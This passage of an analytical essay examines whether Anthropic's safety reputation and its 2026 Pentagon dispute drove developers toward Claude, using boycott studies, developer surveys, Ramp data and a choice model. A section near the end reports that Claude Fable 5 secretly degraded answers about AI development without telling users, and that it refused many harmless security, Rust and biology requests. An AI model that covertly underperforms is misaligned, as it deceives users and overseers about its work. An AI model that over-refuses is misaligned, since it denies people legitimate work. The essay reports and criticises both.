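Brayden King, who studies social movements and business at Northwestern University, examined boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention. King argues that this is because boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. Few cut sales much, because many supporters were never customers and others go back to buying as before.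 He found his cases in newspapers, so the study leaves out boycotts that got no newspaper coverage, which presumably achieved even less.

QuitGPT fits this pattern fairly well. It got enormous publicity, but its effect on user numbers is hard to separate from a decline that was already happening. OpenAI started revising its Pentagon contract within three days, before anyone could know whether the people deleting ChatGPT would come back.

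Economists have had the same difficulty separating a boycott's effect from an existing decline. In 2003 Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie, in *Consumer Boycotts* (2009), estimated that the boycott cut weekly sales by 26% at its peak and by 13% over six months. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz had found no effect in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (2007), once they allowed for the seasons and French wine's years-long decline. ChatGPT was also already losing share before the Pentagon deal, so its 2026 loss should not be attributed entirely to the deal.

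Some boycotts hurt sales. Bud Light lost more than a quarter of its American sales in the months after a conservative boycott in 2023, and sales had not recovered by the end of the year. Drinkers could easily switch to a nearly identical beer, and their friends often saw which one they chose. Chatbots are also easy to replace, and several good ones are free. But people mostly use them in private, and their saved conversations give them a reason to stay.

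Claude's gain resembles a buycott, in which people buy from a company to reward it. When the head of the food company Goya praised Trump in 2020, opponents announced a boycott and supporters a buycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023) that Goya's sales rose 22%, but the gain disappeared within three weeks. Claude's share of American daily users, by contrast, was still growing two months after the ban. The dispute probably persuaded many people to try Claude, but most of those still using it in the summer had presumably found it useful.

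## What software developers say and use

About 80% of the software developers surveyed by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI for at least an hour a day. Claude does well in almost every recent survey of developers, but most of the questions are about tools, so the answers show more about how developers rate Claude than about what they think of Anthropic.

### Which models developers want to keep

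Stack Overflow has surveyed developers every year for 16 years. It first asked about specific AI models in 2025, as it noted in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Of the more than 49,000 people who took part that year, 16,474 answered a question about which models they had used for development work in the past year and which they would like to use in the next.

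Stack Overflow (2025) calculated two percentages from the answers. The admired share is the percentage of a model's recent users who want to keep using it. The desired share is the percentage of all respondents who want to use it, whether or not they already do. The "reasoning" models in the table work through a problem in steps before answering.

| Model | Company | Admired share (%) | Desired share (%) |
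|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic | 67.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini Reasoning | Google | 65.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenAI Reasoning | OpenAI | 63.6 | 25.9 |
| OpenAI GPT | OpenAI | 61.2 | 51.2 |
| Gemini Flash | Google | 56.6 | 24.0 |
| Grok | xAI | 52.0 | 8.9 |

(Stack Overflow's commentary places Claude Sonnet behind Gemini Reasoning, but its own figures put Claude first.)

Claude led GPT by 6.3 points, too much to put down to chance with thousands of users of each. GPT was still far more popular in absolute terms, because 81.4% of respondents had used it and only 42.8% had used Claude Sonnet. Multiplying use by the admired share gives the percentage of all respondents who had used a model and wanted to continue:

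Claude Sonnet: 0.428 × 0.675 = 28.9%

OpenAI GPT: 0.814 × 0.612 = 49.8%

The rest of each desired share must come from people who had not used the model in the past year. For Claude, that is 4.4% of respondents, or about 8% of its non-users. For GPT, it is 1.4%, or about 7% of its non-users. Claude therefore pleased a larger share of its users, but its appeal to non-users was only slightly greater than GPT's. Even this small difference may overstate Claude's relative appeal, since developers who had still not used GPT by 2025 were probably hard to win over.

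The admired share varies too much between products from the same company to be mainly a rating of the company. Google's two models are 8.6 points apart, a wider gap than the one between Claude and GPT. Anthropic's Claude Code, which Stack Overflow listed separately among code editors, had an admired share of only 52.5%, 15 points below Claude Sonnet.

The admired share also tends to be higher for products with few users, because those users have usually chosen them deliberately. Phoenix, a tool for building websites, has fewer users than almost all its competitors and an admired share of 79%. The same effect may explain some of Claude's lead in 2025.

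That explanation is weaker for 2026, when Claude was no longer a minority choice. Stack Overflow received 30,903 responses from 169 countries over seven weeks that summer. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as "neck and neck" in use, with Google "a distant third". Slightly more respondents wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. The 2025 survey compared individual models rather than companies, so the two years aren't exactly comparable. Still, GPT had nearly twice as many users as Claude Sonnet in 2025, and the change in categories is unlikely to explain how Anthropic closed a gap that wide.

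The Pentagon dispute can't have created Anthropic's lead in admiration, because Anthropic already led in July 2025, seven months before the ban. The dispute doesn't seem to have widened the lead dramatically either. Stack Overflow still called the difference small in the summer of 2026, after developers had had months to hear about the dispute.

### What they use at work

An admired share measures what developers say they prefer, while daily use is closer to showing what they prefer in practice. Surveys still rely on developers to report that use accurately. JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, asked more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026 what they used at work for *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). It asked more than 15,000 between May and July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

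Most of the tools in the table are coding agents, which can edit files and run programs with little supervision. GitHub Copilot belongs to Microsoft, Codex to OpenAI and Antigravity to Google. Cursor is a code editor that lets people choose among several companies' models.

| Tool | Used at work, January 2026 (%) | Used at work, May–July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18 | 39 |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 | 21 |
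| Codex | 3 | 16 |
| Cursor | 18 | 12 |
| Antigravity | 6 | 6 |

The share of developers using Claude Code more than doubled in about five months and reached 47% in the United States. Most of these developers were doing more than trying it out, since 31% of all developers surveyed named it as the tool they used most.

Claude Code was already growing quickly before the ban and the boycott of ChatGPT, so those events may not explain its rise between the two surveys. According to JetBrains, about 3% of developers used it at work in the spring of 2025, and 18% did by January, before most people had heard of the dispute. Developers also kept adopting OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after the company signed the Pentagon's contract. Its use grew about fivefold between January and the summer, proportionally faster than Claude Code's.

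The January figure for Codex also understates OpenAI's popularity with developers, because many were copying code in and out of the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot instead. At that point 28% of developers used ChatGPT this way for coding at work, compared with 7% who used Claude's chatbot.

In JetBrains' January survey, 91% of developers who used Claude Code were satisfied with it, and its net promoter score of 54 was the highest of any tool. This score is the percentage of users who would enthusiastically recommend a product minus the percentage who would not recommend it, so it can range from −100 to +100. A score of 54 could mean that 64% would enthusiastically recommend Claude Code and 10% would not recommend it.

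Developers don't always choose the tools they use at work. In January, 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used GitHub Copilot, compared with 29% of developers overall. Large companies often buy software in bulk from their existing suppliers, and their employees use what the company buys. A developer may likewise use Claude Code because a manager chose it.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed about 900 engineers in January and February 2026, and 46% named Claude Code as the tool they love most. According to *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), respondents mentioned Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for coding more often than all other models combined. ChatGPT still led among chatbots. Most respondents used two to four AI tools.

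The survey began before Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models, and most of the fieldwork probably took place before the ban on 27 February. Anthropic's public refusal therefore explains little of the enthusiasm the survey recorded.

### How they feel about the models

Sacha Greif runs the State of Web Dev AI surveys through Devographics, a group known for its yearly surveys of web developers. The surveys ask developers whether they use each model and how they feel about it. More than 4,000 people answered the first one, in early 2025. Greif (2025) reported in *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* that ChatGPT was the best liked, with 53.1% of respondents positive about it and 7.3% negative. Claude was rated positively by 45.9% and negatively by 8.6%, and Microsoft Copilot positively by 20.4% and negatively by 28.5%.

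ChatGPT had more users than Claude, which gave it more chances to win approval. Excluding neutral opinions partly corrects for this, and 88% of the remaining opinions about ChatGPT were positive, compared with 84% for Claude. Anthropic was already known for caution in 2025, but web developers liked its main competitor's product at least as much as Claude.

By the second survey, in spring 2026, ChatGPT had lost that advantage. CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement* reports that 88.4% of the 7,258 participants had used ChatGPT and 82.1% had used Claude. On the podcast *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, Bos and Tolinski (2026) discussed the survey's charts, which showed that 10% of respondents had used ChatGPT and felt negative about it, compared with 2% for Claude. The two had similar numbers of users, so ChatGPT's wider use can't explain that difference.

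The improvement in Claude's position came mostly from ChatGPT's decline. The share who felt positive about Claude was 46%, almost the same as a year earlier. According to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blogger's summary of the results, satisfaction with OpenAI was falling and Gemini was the only major model to gain any. If that is right, overall satisfaction with Claude did not rise in the year Anthropic defied the Pentagon, though it could have risen among long-standing users if newer users were less satisfied. The fall in Claude's negative share, from 8.6% to 2%, is harder to interpret because the 2026 figure counts only people who had used Claude, while the 2025 figure may include others.

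Claude had a clearer lead in paid use. Bos and Tolinski reported that 69% of respondents paid for Claude, about 50% for OpenAI's models and 32% for Gemini. Among coding agents, 58% paid for Claude Code, 42% for GitHub Copilot and 24% for Codex. *The Hype Meets the Data* describes Claude as the model that developers most often pay for "out of their own pockets", but the survey question covered what "you or your company" pay for, so the 69% includes developers whose companies paid for it.

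Greif's list of options also affected the results. Cursor was not among the coding agents listed, so respondents had to type it in, and only 4% wrote that they paid for it. Others named Copilot as a model, although it is a product that runs several companies' models. Bos and Tolinski concluded that many developers don't know which model they are using. Their opinion about "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is an opinion about an app, which is a less direct judgement of the company that trained the model.

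### Grok and the Pentagon

Some developers judge a product by its maker. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, was the most disliked model in the 2026 survey, and *The Hype Meets the Data* reports that many respondents raised moral and political objections to it. These objections came from people who chose to write a comment, so they don't show how many others agreed.

Such objections barely show up in a product's admired share, the percentage of its users who want to keep using it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, Grok's admired share was 52%, slightly higher than those of DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta's Llama. That figure leaves out developers who refuse to use Grok on principle, just as OpenAI's would leave out anyone who had boycotted it for a full year. Surveys that ask everyone for an opinion, as Greif's did, are better at finding people who avoid a product for moral reasons.

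At least in 2025, few developers avoided AI entirely on ethical grounds. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) found that 130 of roughly 3,000 respondents, or 4%, said they used no AI tools. Some had employers who forbade the tools and others didn't find them helpful, so fewer than 4% avoided AI for ethical reasons.

Greif's 2026 survey also asked developers which general risks of AI concerned them most. Losing their jobs came first, but military use also scored "quite high", according to *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026). Greif thought the concern about military use made sense because the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news during the survey.

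He may be right, but there is no earlier figure to compare against, and developers may have worried about military AI long before anyone asked them. He left most ethical questions out of his 2025 survey for lack of time. He did ask whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and most respondents were neutral, leaning slightly towards optimism.

Developers who worry about military use of AI, like members of the public who do, don't necessarily support Anthropic. A developer who opposes all military AI has reason to object to both Anthropic and OpenAI, since both agreed to supply the Pentagon.

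Developers are more divided about AI in general than their use of it suggests. *State of Devs 2026* (2026), another Devographics survey, which 5,463 people answered between 5 July and 5 September, asked for their overall opinion of AI on a nine-step scale from "100% negative" to "100% positive". Devographics reported that 49% felt positive and 42% negative. The counts in its chart are slightly more favorable to AI, at 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral. In total, 314 people chose "100% negative" and 150 chose "100% positive".

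Stack Overflow's respondents were much more positive that summer, with 62% holding a favourable attitude and 21.5% an unfavourable one. Stack Overflow asked about using AI tools at work, while Devographics asked about AI as a whole. The surveys also had different respondents, but the difference in questions alone could explain much of the gap, since a developer can like a tool that fixes bugs and still dislike AI's effect on jobs or the environment.

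### Trust in the output and trust in the maker

Headlines about whether developers "trust AI" nearly always refer to the accuracy of its output. In Stack Overflow's survey (2025), 33% of respondents said they trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% said they distrusted it. In a 2025 survey by the team behind Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 88% of those who answered used AI tools at least monthly, but 45% expressed distrust in the output.

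These answers are about a model's ability. None of the trust figures in these developer surveys comes from a question about the company's integrity, such as Morning Consult's, which asked the public whether they trusted each company to do the right thing.

Stack Overflow's figures need care even as a measure of trust in AI's output, because the survey question changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2026 the company announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", though its 2025 results give 33%. Respondents in 2025 chose from a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", while those in 2026 chose from statements about when they trusted AI. The 14,304 people who answered in 2026 responded as follows.

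| Answer in 2026 | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0 |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3 |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3 |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6 |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3 |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5 |

Stack Overflow got its 87% by adding up the four answers that begin with "trust":

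48.0 + 16.3 + 16.3 + 6.6 = 87.2

A developer who uses AI every day and checks everything it produces could have been counted as distrusting AI in 2025 and trusting it in 2026 without changing their opinions or habits. Asked about accuracy in 2025, this developer might well have answered "somewhat distrust". In 2026, the natural answer was that they trust AI when its output is easy to verify, which Stack Overflow counted as trust.

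With a stricter definition of trust, the rise becomes a fall. Only 22.9% of respondents trusted AI for many tasks, whether or not those included important decisions, compared with the 33% who trusted its accuracy in 2025. This comparison is no fairer than Stack Overflow's. The 2025 question didn't mention tasks, so the two sets of answers can't show how much trust changed.

Stack Overflow's question about attitudes to AI tools changed much less, so it is a useful check. Favourable answers rose from about 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, and unfavourable ones from 20% to 21.5%. If trust had almost tripled, attitudes should have improved more. "Very favourable" answers did rise from 23% to 32%, so some developers probably became more confident in AI, but most of the jump in trust from 33% to 87% looks like a result of the new wording.

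### Who answers these surveys

The developer surveys are less reliable than their large numbers of respondents make them look. Our World in Data, which republishes some of Stack Overflow's figures, cautions that the respondents choose to take part and are not a random sample. Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are most likely to see the invitation. When it opened the 2026 survey, it also asked people to share the link as widely as they could (*The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only*, 2026).

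Selection bias arises if the people who answer differ from other developers in a way that affects the result. Suppose that 40% of all developers prefer Claude, and that they are one and a half times as likely as everyone else to fill in a survey about AI. The share of respondents who prefer Claude would then be:

(0.4 × 1.5) / (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 50%

The survey would overstate Claude's support by ten points. Collecting 30,000 answers instead of 900 would reduce random error but not this overstatement.

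Self-selection can bias these surveys in either direction. According to the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey's own introduction, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Stack Overflow's survey may have the opposite bias. Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) used 65,437 responses, more than twice as many as the 2026 survey, in which 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who now ask Claude or ChatGPT instead are less likely to see the survey, so those who remain could be less enthusiastic about AI than those who left.

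Only a third of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey answered the question about models, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the one about trust. Developers with no interest in AI may have skipped these questions.

Survey results also depend on who responds. In the State of Web Dev AI survey, 58% of women and non-binary respondents were concerned about AI's use of resources, compared with 37% of men, so a survey with too few people from the first group would understate that concern. Tool use also varies by country. JetBrains found that 28% of developers in China used Cursor at work in January, compared with 18% worldwide. China was not among the ten largest national groups of respondents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey.

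JetBrains recruited respondents more carefully than the others did. It advertised its January survey on Instagram and the Chinese site Zhihu without mentioning AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. It set quotas for each region and weighted the answers to match the developer population more closely. About 16% of the responses came from its own research panel.

These precautions help, but weighting can correct only for characteristics a pollster measured. JetBrains weighted its January results by region, coding experience and familiarity with its own products. If Claude's admirers were more willing to answer than other developers with the same background, weighting would not have corrected for that. JetBrains acknowledged in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that its own customers may have been more likely to respond. To compensate, it cut their share of the 2025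 responses by a tenth, but it said in *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025) that it could not rule out every unexpected fluctuation.

JetBrains also has a commercial interest, because it sells coding agents that compete with Claude Code and offers Claude and Codex inside its products. There is little sign that this distorted the ranking, since JetBrains reported that only about 9% of developers used its own AI tools at work in the summer of 2026.

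Estimates of Claude Code's popularity vary widely, partly because the surveys used different methods. Stack Overflow put its use at 66%, apparently among people who use coding agents. Greif found that 62.9% of web developers had used it at some point, which made it second to GitHub Copilot. JetBrains found that 39% of professional developers use it at work. The JetBrains figure is the best guide to how many developers rely on Claude Code, because it excludes people who only tried the tool once and comes from the most carefully recruited sample. Although that figure is the lowest of the three, Claude Code still had almost twice as many users as any competitor in that survey.

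## Whether safety positioning explains developers' choices

Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and it makes the coding agent that professional developers use most. Its caution may have attracted some of them, or they may just like the product. If caution matters to developers, they should have moved towards Claude when the Pentagon dispute made headlines, and some should be willing to accept a little inconvenience or expense to stay with a company they approve of.

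### Before and after the ban

Claude was ahead on several measures before the ban of 27 February 2026. It was the most admired model in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and Claude Code had the most satisfied users in JetBrains' January 2026 survey. Anthropic also led in sales to companies that build AI models into their own software, where developers usually have a say in which model to use. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) cites a December 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic took 40% of this spending and OpenAI 27%.

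Among developers who had heard of Claude Code, the share using it also rose. In the spring of 2025, JetBrains found that 31% of developers had heard of it and about 3% used it at work, or roughly one in ten of those who had heard of it. By January 2026, 57% had heard of it and 18% used it, or almost one in three. The ban can't have caused that change, and the obvious explanation is that the product had improved.

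Claude already led among developers before the dispute, so the dispute did not make it popular with them. Anthropic's reputation for caution also came before the ban, so it could still be a cause. But Anthropic was already promoting itself as the careful company in 2023, and in the middle of that year fewer than 1% of the businesses tracked by the expense-management company Ramp were paying for its products, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. The reputation was years old by 2025, so it can't by itself explain why use took off then. At most, it helped once the product was good enough to compete.

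The dispute could still have added to Claude's lead. The table shows Ramp's published figures for the percentage of its American business customers that pay each AI company.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7 | 36.8 |
| January 2026 | 19.5 | 35.9 |
| March 2026 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| April 2026 | 34.4 | 32.3 |

(The first two rows come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and the last from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The March figures are April's minus the changes Axios reported for that month, which it gave as percentages but which appear to be percentage points.)

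Anthropic gained 2.8 points in January, about 11 in February and March together, and 3.8 in April. At the average monthly rate of January and April, it would have gained 6.6 points in February and March, about 4.5 fewer than it did. The extra gain is consistent with an effect of the dispute, but nearly all of February came before the ban, and Axios credited some of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code going viral early in the year. The ban also gave military contractors a reason to avoid Anthropic.

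OpenAI's share barely changed between January and March, so most of Anthropic's new customers can't have been companies leaving OpenAI. Many businesses paid for both. Axios reported in February that about 79% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also paid Anthropic, but that is impossible because 79% of OpenAI's 35.9% share is 28%, more than Anthropic's entire share. The figure makes sense as the share of Anthropic's customers that also paid OpenAI. OpenAI's share fell 2.9 points in April, which seems late for a protest against a deal announced in February, although some companies may have had to wait for their contracts to expire.

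Ramp's customers are more enthusiastic about technology than most businesses, and its data show what companies pay for rather than what their developers would choose. JetBrains surveys developers directly. In its surveys, the use of Claude Code at work grew by about 1.5 percentage points a month between September 2025 and January 2026, then by about 4 points a month until the summer. That acceleration is also consistent with an effect of the dispute, but OpenAI's Codex grew rapidly in the same months. JetBrains found that the share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% to 65% after OpenAI launched a desktop app for it and promoted it in ChatGPT.

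By August OpenAI was gaining ground again among Ramp's customers, though Anthropic was still ahead. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) described this shift, as did Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), which concluded that businesses aren't very loyal and change models according to performance, price and restrictions on their data. If the Pentagon deal did put many companies off OpenAI, the effect weakened within six months.

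### What engineers say they look for

The 2026 AI Engineering Report asked engineers how they choose a model. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, ran the survey with the software companies Notion and Vercel between 16 May and 15 June, and received just over 1,000 responses. Most came from people who build products with AI, including founders and managers as well as engineers. Respondents could name up to three considerations in choosing a model "for production", meaning use in a working product. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* lists the six most common answers.

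| Consideration | Named in the top three (%) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or quality | 67 |
| Agentic capability (how well the model uses tools and carries out tasks) | 53 |
| Cost | 53 |
| Privacy and data | 33 |
| Ecosystem and developer experience | 20 |
| Reliability | 20 |

The published chart shows only the six most popular answers, and the report mentions just one other, whether a model is open or closed, which 5% chose. It's therefore unclear whether respondents could choose the ethics or conduct of the company behind the model. If they could, at most 20% did, because a more popular answer would have appeared in the chart. If they couldn't, the survey provides no evidence about whether it mattered to them.

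A list of top priorities can also miss something that people care about. Barr Yaron of Amplify Partners was surprised that so few respondents named reliability, meaning that the service stays up. Yaron (2026) suggested in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* that reliability may have become a threshold, so that once every model under consideration is reliable enough, engineers choose on other grounds. A company's conduct could work the same way. An engineer might refuse to consider Grok because of Elon Musk, find Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all acceptable, and choose among those three on quality and price. That engineer would have no reason to list ethics among the top three considerations.

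A third of respondents named privacy. Of the answers, it is the closest to trust in a company, because a business that sends its code or customer records to an AI company can't fully check what happens to them. A safety-focused stance doesn't guarantee an advantage on privacy, though. The Information ran the headline "Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Restrict Anthropic Use Over Data Fears".

Most respondents didn't have to settle on one company. Amplify Partners reports that 87% used more than one model, counting everyone except the 13% who used a single model. Notion gives 81% because it also excludes the 6% who answered "other". Of all respondents, 44% sent different kinds of task to different models, 26% ran several models and compared the results, and 11% chose by cost. People who compare outputs have little reason to think about who made each model. But someone who pays for both Claude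 and GPT can favour one company by giving it a little more work, and a survey covering only which models people use would not show this.

### How much a small preference can do

A simple model of choice shows when a liking for a company's conduct would matter. Suppose a developer is choosing between tools A and B, and *d* is A's total advantage, counting quality, price, habit and everything else the developer cares about. The chance of choosing A is:

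1 / (1 + e^−d)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If the tools are equally attractive, *d* is 0 and the chance is 50%. An advantage of 1 raises it to 73%, and a disadvantage of 1 lowers it to 27%.

Now suppose that the company behind A has a better reputation for safety, and that this adds a bonus of 0.2. If the tools are otherwise equal, A's share rises from 50% to 55%:

1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55

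If A is much worse, with a disadvantage of 3, the same bonus raises its share only from 4.7% to 5.7%:

1 / (1 + e^3) = 0.047

1 / (1 + e^2.8) = 0.057

The bonus is worth five points in a close contest but only one in a lopsided one, whether the company is ahead or behind, because few developers are close to changing their minds when one tool is clearly better. Sanders and Schneier argued that a moral brand is valuable because the leading AI models perform about equally well. On this model, they are right that the brand's value depends on similar performance, but performance isn't always similar. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick found it better than almost every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". A developer who agreed had a good reason to choose it regardless of their opinion of Anthropic.

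The same formula roughly estimates how much of Claude Code's growth such a preference could explain. In January, 18% of developers used Claude Code at work. If a bonus of 0.2 had appeared after the ban and nothing else had changed, that share would have risen to about 21%, but it reached 39%. A much larger bonus could account for more of the rise, but it would not easily explain why Codex also grew so fast.

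The result for lopsided contests assumes that all developers have the same small preference. If instead 95% don't care about a company's conduct and 5% will use only A, A's share at equal quality rises from 50% to 52.5%. With a disadvantage of 3, its share doubles from 4.7% to about 9.5%, because the committed 5% stay with A however bad it is. A small group with strong principles can therefore matter much more to an unpopular product than to a popular one.

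### When caution gets in the way

Anthropic tested its users' patience in June 2026 with its restrictions on Claude Fable 5. The model belonged to a class that the company had earlier thought too dangerous to release, mainly because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic added safeguards that sent many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model and told the user. But Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling the user.

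Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that it "paints Anthropic clearly as anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Some of the critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible.

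The hidden safeguard had both a safety purpose and a commercial one. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic wrote that recent models can speed up their own development, a risk it says it takes seriously, and that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms of service. A rule that slows dangerous AI research also slows Anthropic's competitors, while Anthropic's own researchers keep the full model. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, argued that this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing.

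Anthropic said it kept the safeguard hidden because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one needs to be more robust and takes longer to build, whereas a hidden one can target fewer requests. This is a fair engineering point, but the secrecy leaves users unable to tell a bad answer from a sabotaged one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change and said it would be better still to drop this whole category of refusals.

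Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected only about 0.03% of traffic, so most of the anger can't have come from developers who had lost much work to it. Some critics did the research the safeguard targeted, but others seem to have objected to the principle. The episode is therefore decent evidence that AI specialists judge a company by its conduct, and in this case conduct that Anthropic presented as safe made them think worse of it.

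Ordinary refusals caused less scandal but affected more people. *False Positives*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, describes problems in July for developers working in C, C++ and Rust. Words such as "security", "hook" and "unsafe" could make Fable block a request or hand it to an older model. This is a particular problem in Rust, where "unsafe" is part of the language. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

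Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic announced that a better filter had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

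In the choice model, refusing a harmless request lowers a tool's quality. If mistaken refusals subtract 0.3 for Claude and Anthropic's reputation adds 0.2, the net effect is −0.1, and Claude's share in an otherwise equal contest falls to 47.5%. A developer can admire Anthropic's caution and still stop using Claude because that caution leads it to refuse harmless requests.

Some annoyances had nothing to do with safety. In May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* listed threats to Anthropic's lead, including frequent outages and an incentive to steer customers towards expensive models. (Uber had already spent its whole AI budget for 2026.) Restrictions on which outside coding tools can run on a Claude subscription are also mainly commercial, because they protect Anthropic's income and its own coding tool. Anthropic's filter against distillation, which means training a model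 on a stronger model's answers, is harder to classify. A help page lists it among Anthropic's safety filters, and it may keep dangerous abilities from careless people, but it also stops competitors from copying a product that was expensive to make.

### Did developers leave?

Usage figures from the summer can't isolate the effect of Fable's safeguards, because too much else changed at the same time. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off all access to Fable when the Trump administration put export controls on it, according to Mike Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt. The model returned around the start of July with new guardrails, and Harvey (2026), in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*, reported mixed reactions from developers.

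Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reports that in the week of the launch, OpenAI also offered businesses two free months of Codex if they switched from a competitor, along with a tool that moved their settings across in one click. Within hours, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until 13 July. A company that left Claude that month might have been angry about hidden safeguards, unable to use Fable, or attracted by the free months.

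There is no sign of a mass departure. JetBrains collected its summer figures between May and July, a period covering the launch, the apology and the withdrawal. It found Claude Code well ahead of GitHub Copilot, which had led in January. JetBrains didn't publish monthly figures, so the average could hide a smaller loss in June.

Individual accounts help show why developers switch tools, though a few blog posts can't represent all developers. In *Goodbye Claude, Hello Pi*, Caleb (2026) describes giving up Claude Code as a main coding tool in September, after more than a year, because of "many small frustrations" with the product. Claude Code had been slow to support a standard file format for instructions, and it could connect only one session at a time to the code editor. Anthropic had also released 244 versions that year, and more than three-quarters of them changed the instructions or tool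 descriptions given to the model, which could disrupt a working setup.

A week later, developers were moving the other way for similar reasons. Schmalbach (2026), in *Codex Users Are Fleeing to Claude Code*, linked the shift to OpenAI's decision on 29 September to halve the usage allowance on one of its expensive plans and add a $500 plan. Anthropic had released a new model, Opus 5.5, a week earlier. Other developers like Claude Code but not Anthropic's prices. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some run it with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI. Someone who chose Claude Code mainly to support Anthropic's safety stance would be unlikely to do that.

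### The case for an effect

The moral and political objections that many web developers raised to Grok are the clearest sign that a company's conduct can affect how developers see its product. Developers may penalize a company they object to more than they reward one they approve of. They give up very little by avoiding Grok when several other models are at least as good. They also give up little by leaving ChatGPT for Claude on principle if the two are close in quality, so some have probably done it.

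After the app-store surge, Quartz remarked that sticking to principles, "or at least being seen to, is its own kind of marketing". Such publicity could also reach developers, who use chatbots at home and talk to other people who do. A developer who tried Claude because of the dispute and kept it because it wrote good code might honestly give quality as the reason in a survey, which would then not record the dispute's role. Ramp's figures for February and March are consistent with some effect of this kind, but not with one that explains most of Anthropic's growth.

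Safety may also win customers by making the product better. Among teams in the AI Engineering Report that use agents, the share whose agents can change data rose from 52% in 2025 to about 90% in 2026. Most still require a person's approval, but a quarter let agents act entirely on their own. When asked where agents fail or frustrate them most, 61% named hallucinations (false statements made with confidence) and 27% the need for heavy supervision. It is in such a business's interest to use a model that follows instructions, admits mistakes and asks before taking drastic steps. If Anthropic's safety research produces such a model, it can attract even buyers who haven't thought about issues like autonomous weapons.

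These buyers would probably call what they want "quality", so a survey could understate the value of safety work even if it listed safety as a separate answer. The report contains slight evidence of this. Only 15% of respondents named safety or policy among the things they monitor most closely once a product is running, while 56% named quality or success at the task and 37% named hallucinations.

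The safety a buyer wants sometimes differs from the safety Anthropic is known for. An agent that won't delete a customer's database protects the buyer, while a model that won't help design a virus protects everyone else and inconveniences the buyer when its filter blocks harmless work by mistake. Anthropic's two limits on military use don't improve an ordinary company's software. Fable's hidden safeguard put these two kinds of safety in conflict, because it was meant to protect the public by making the tool less dependable for the person using it.

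### An experiment that would separate the causes

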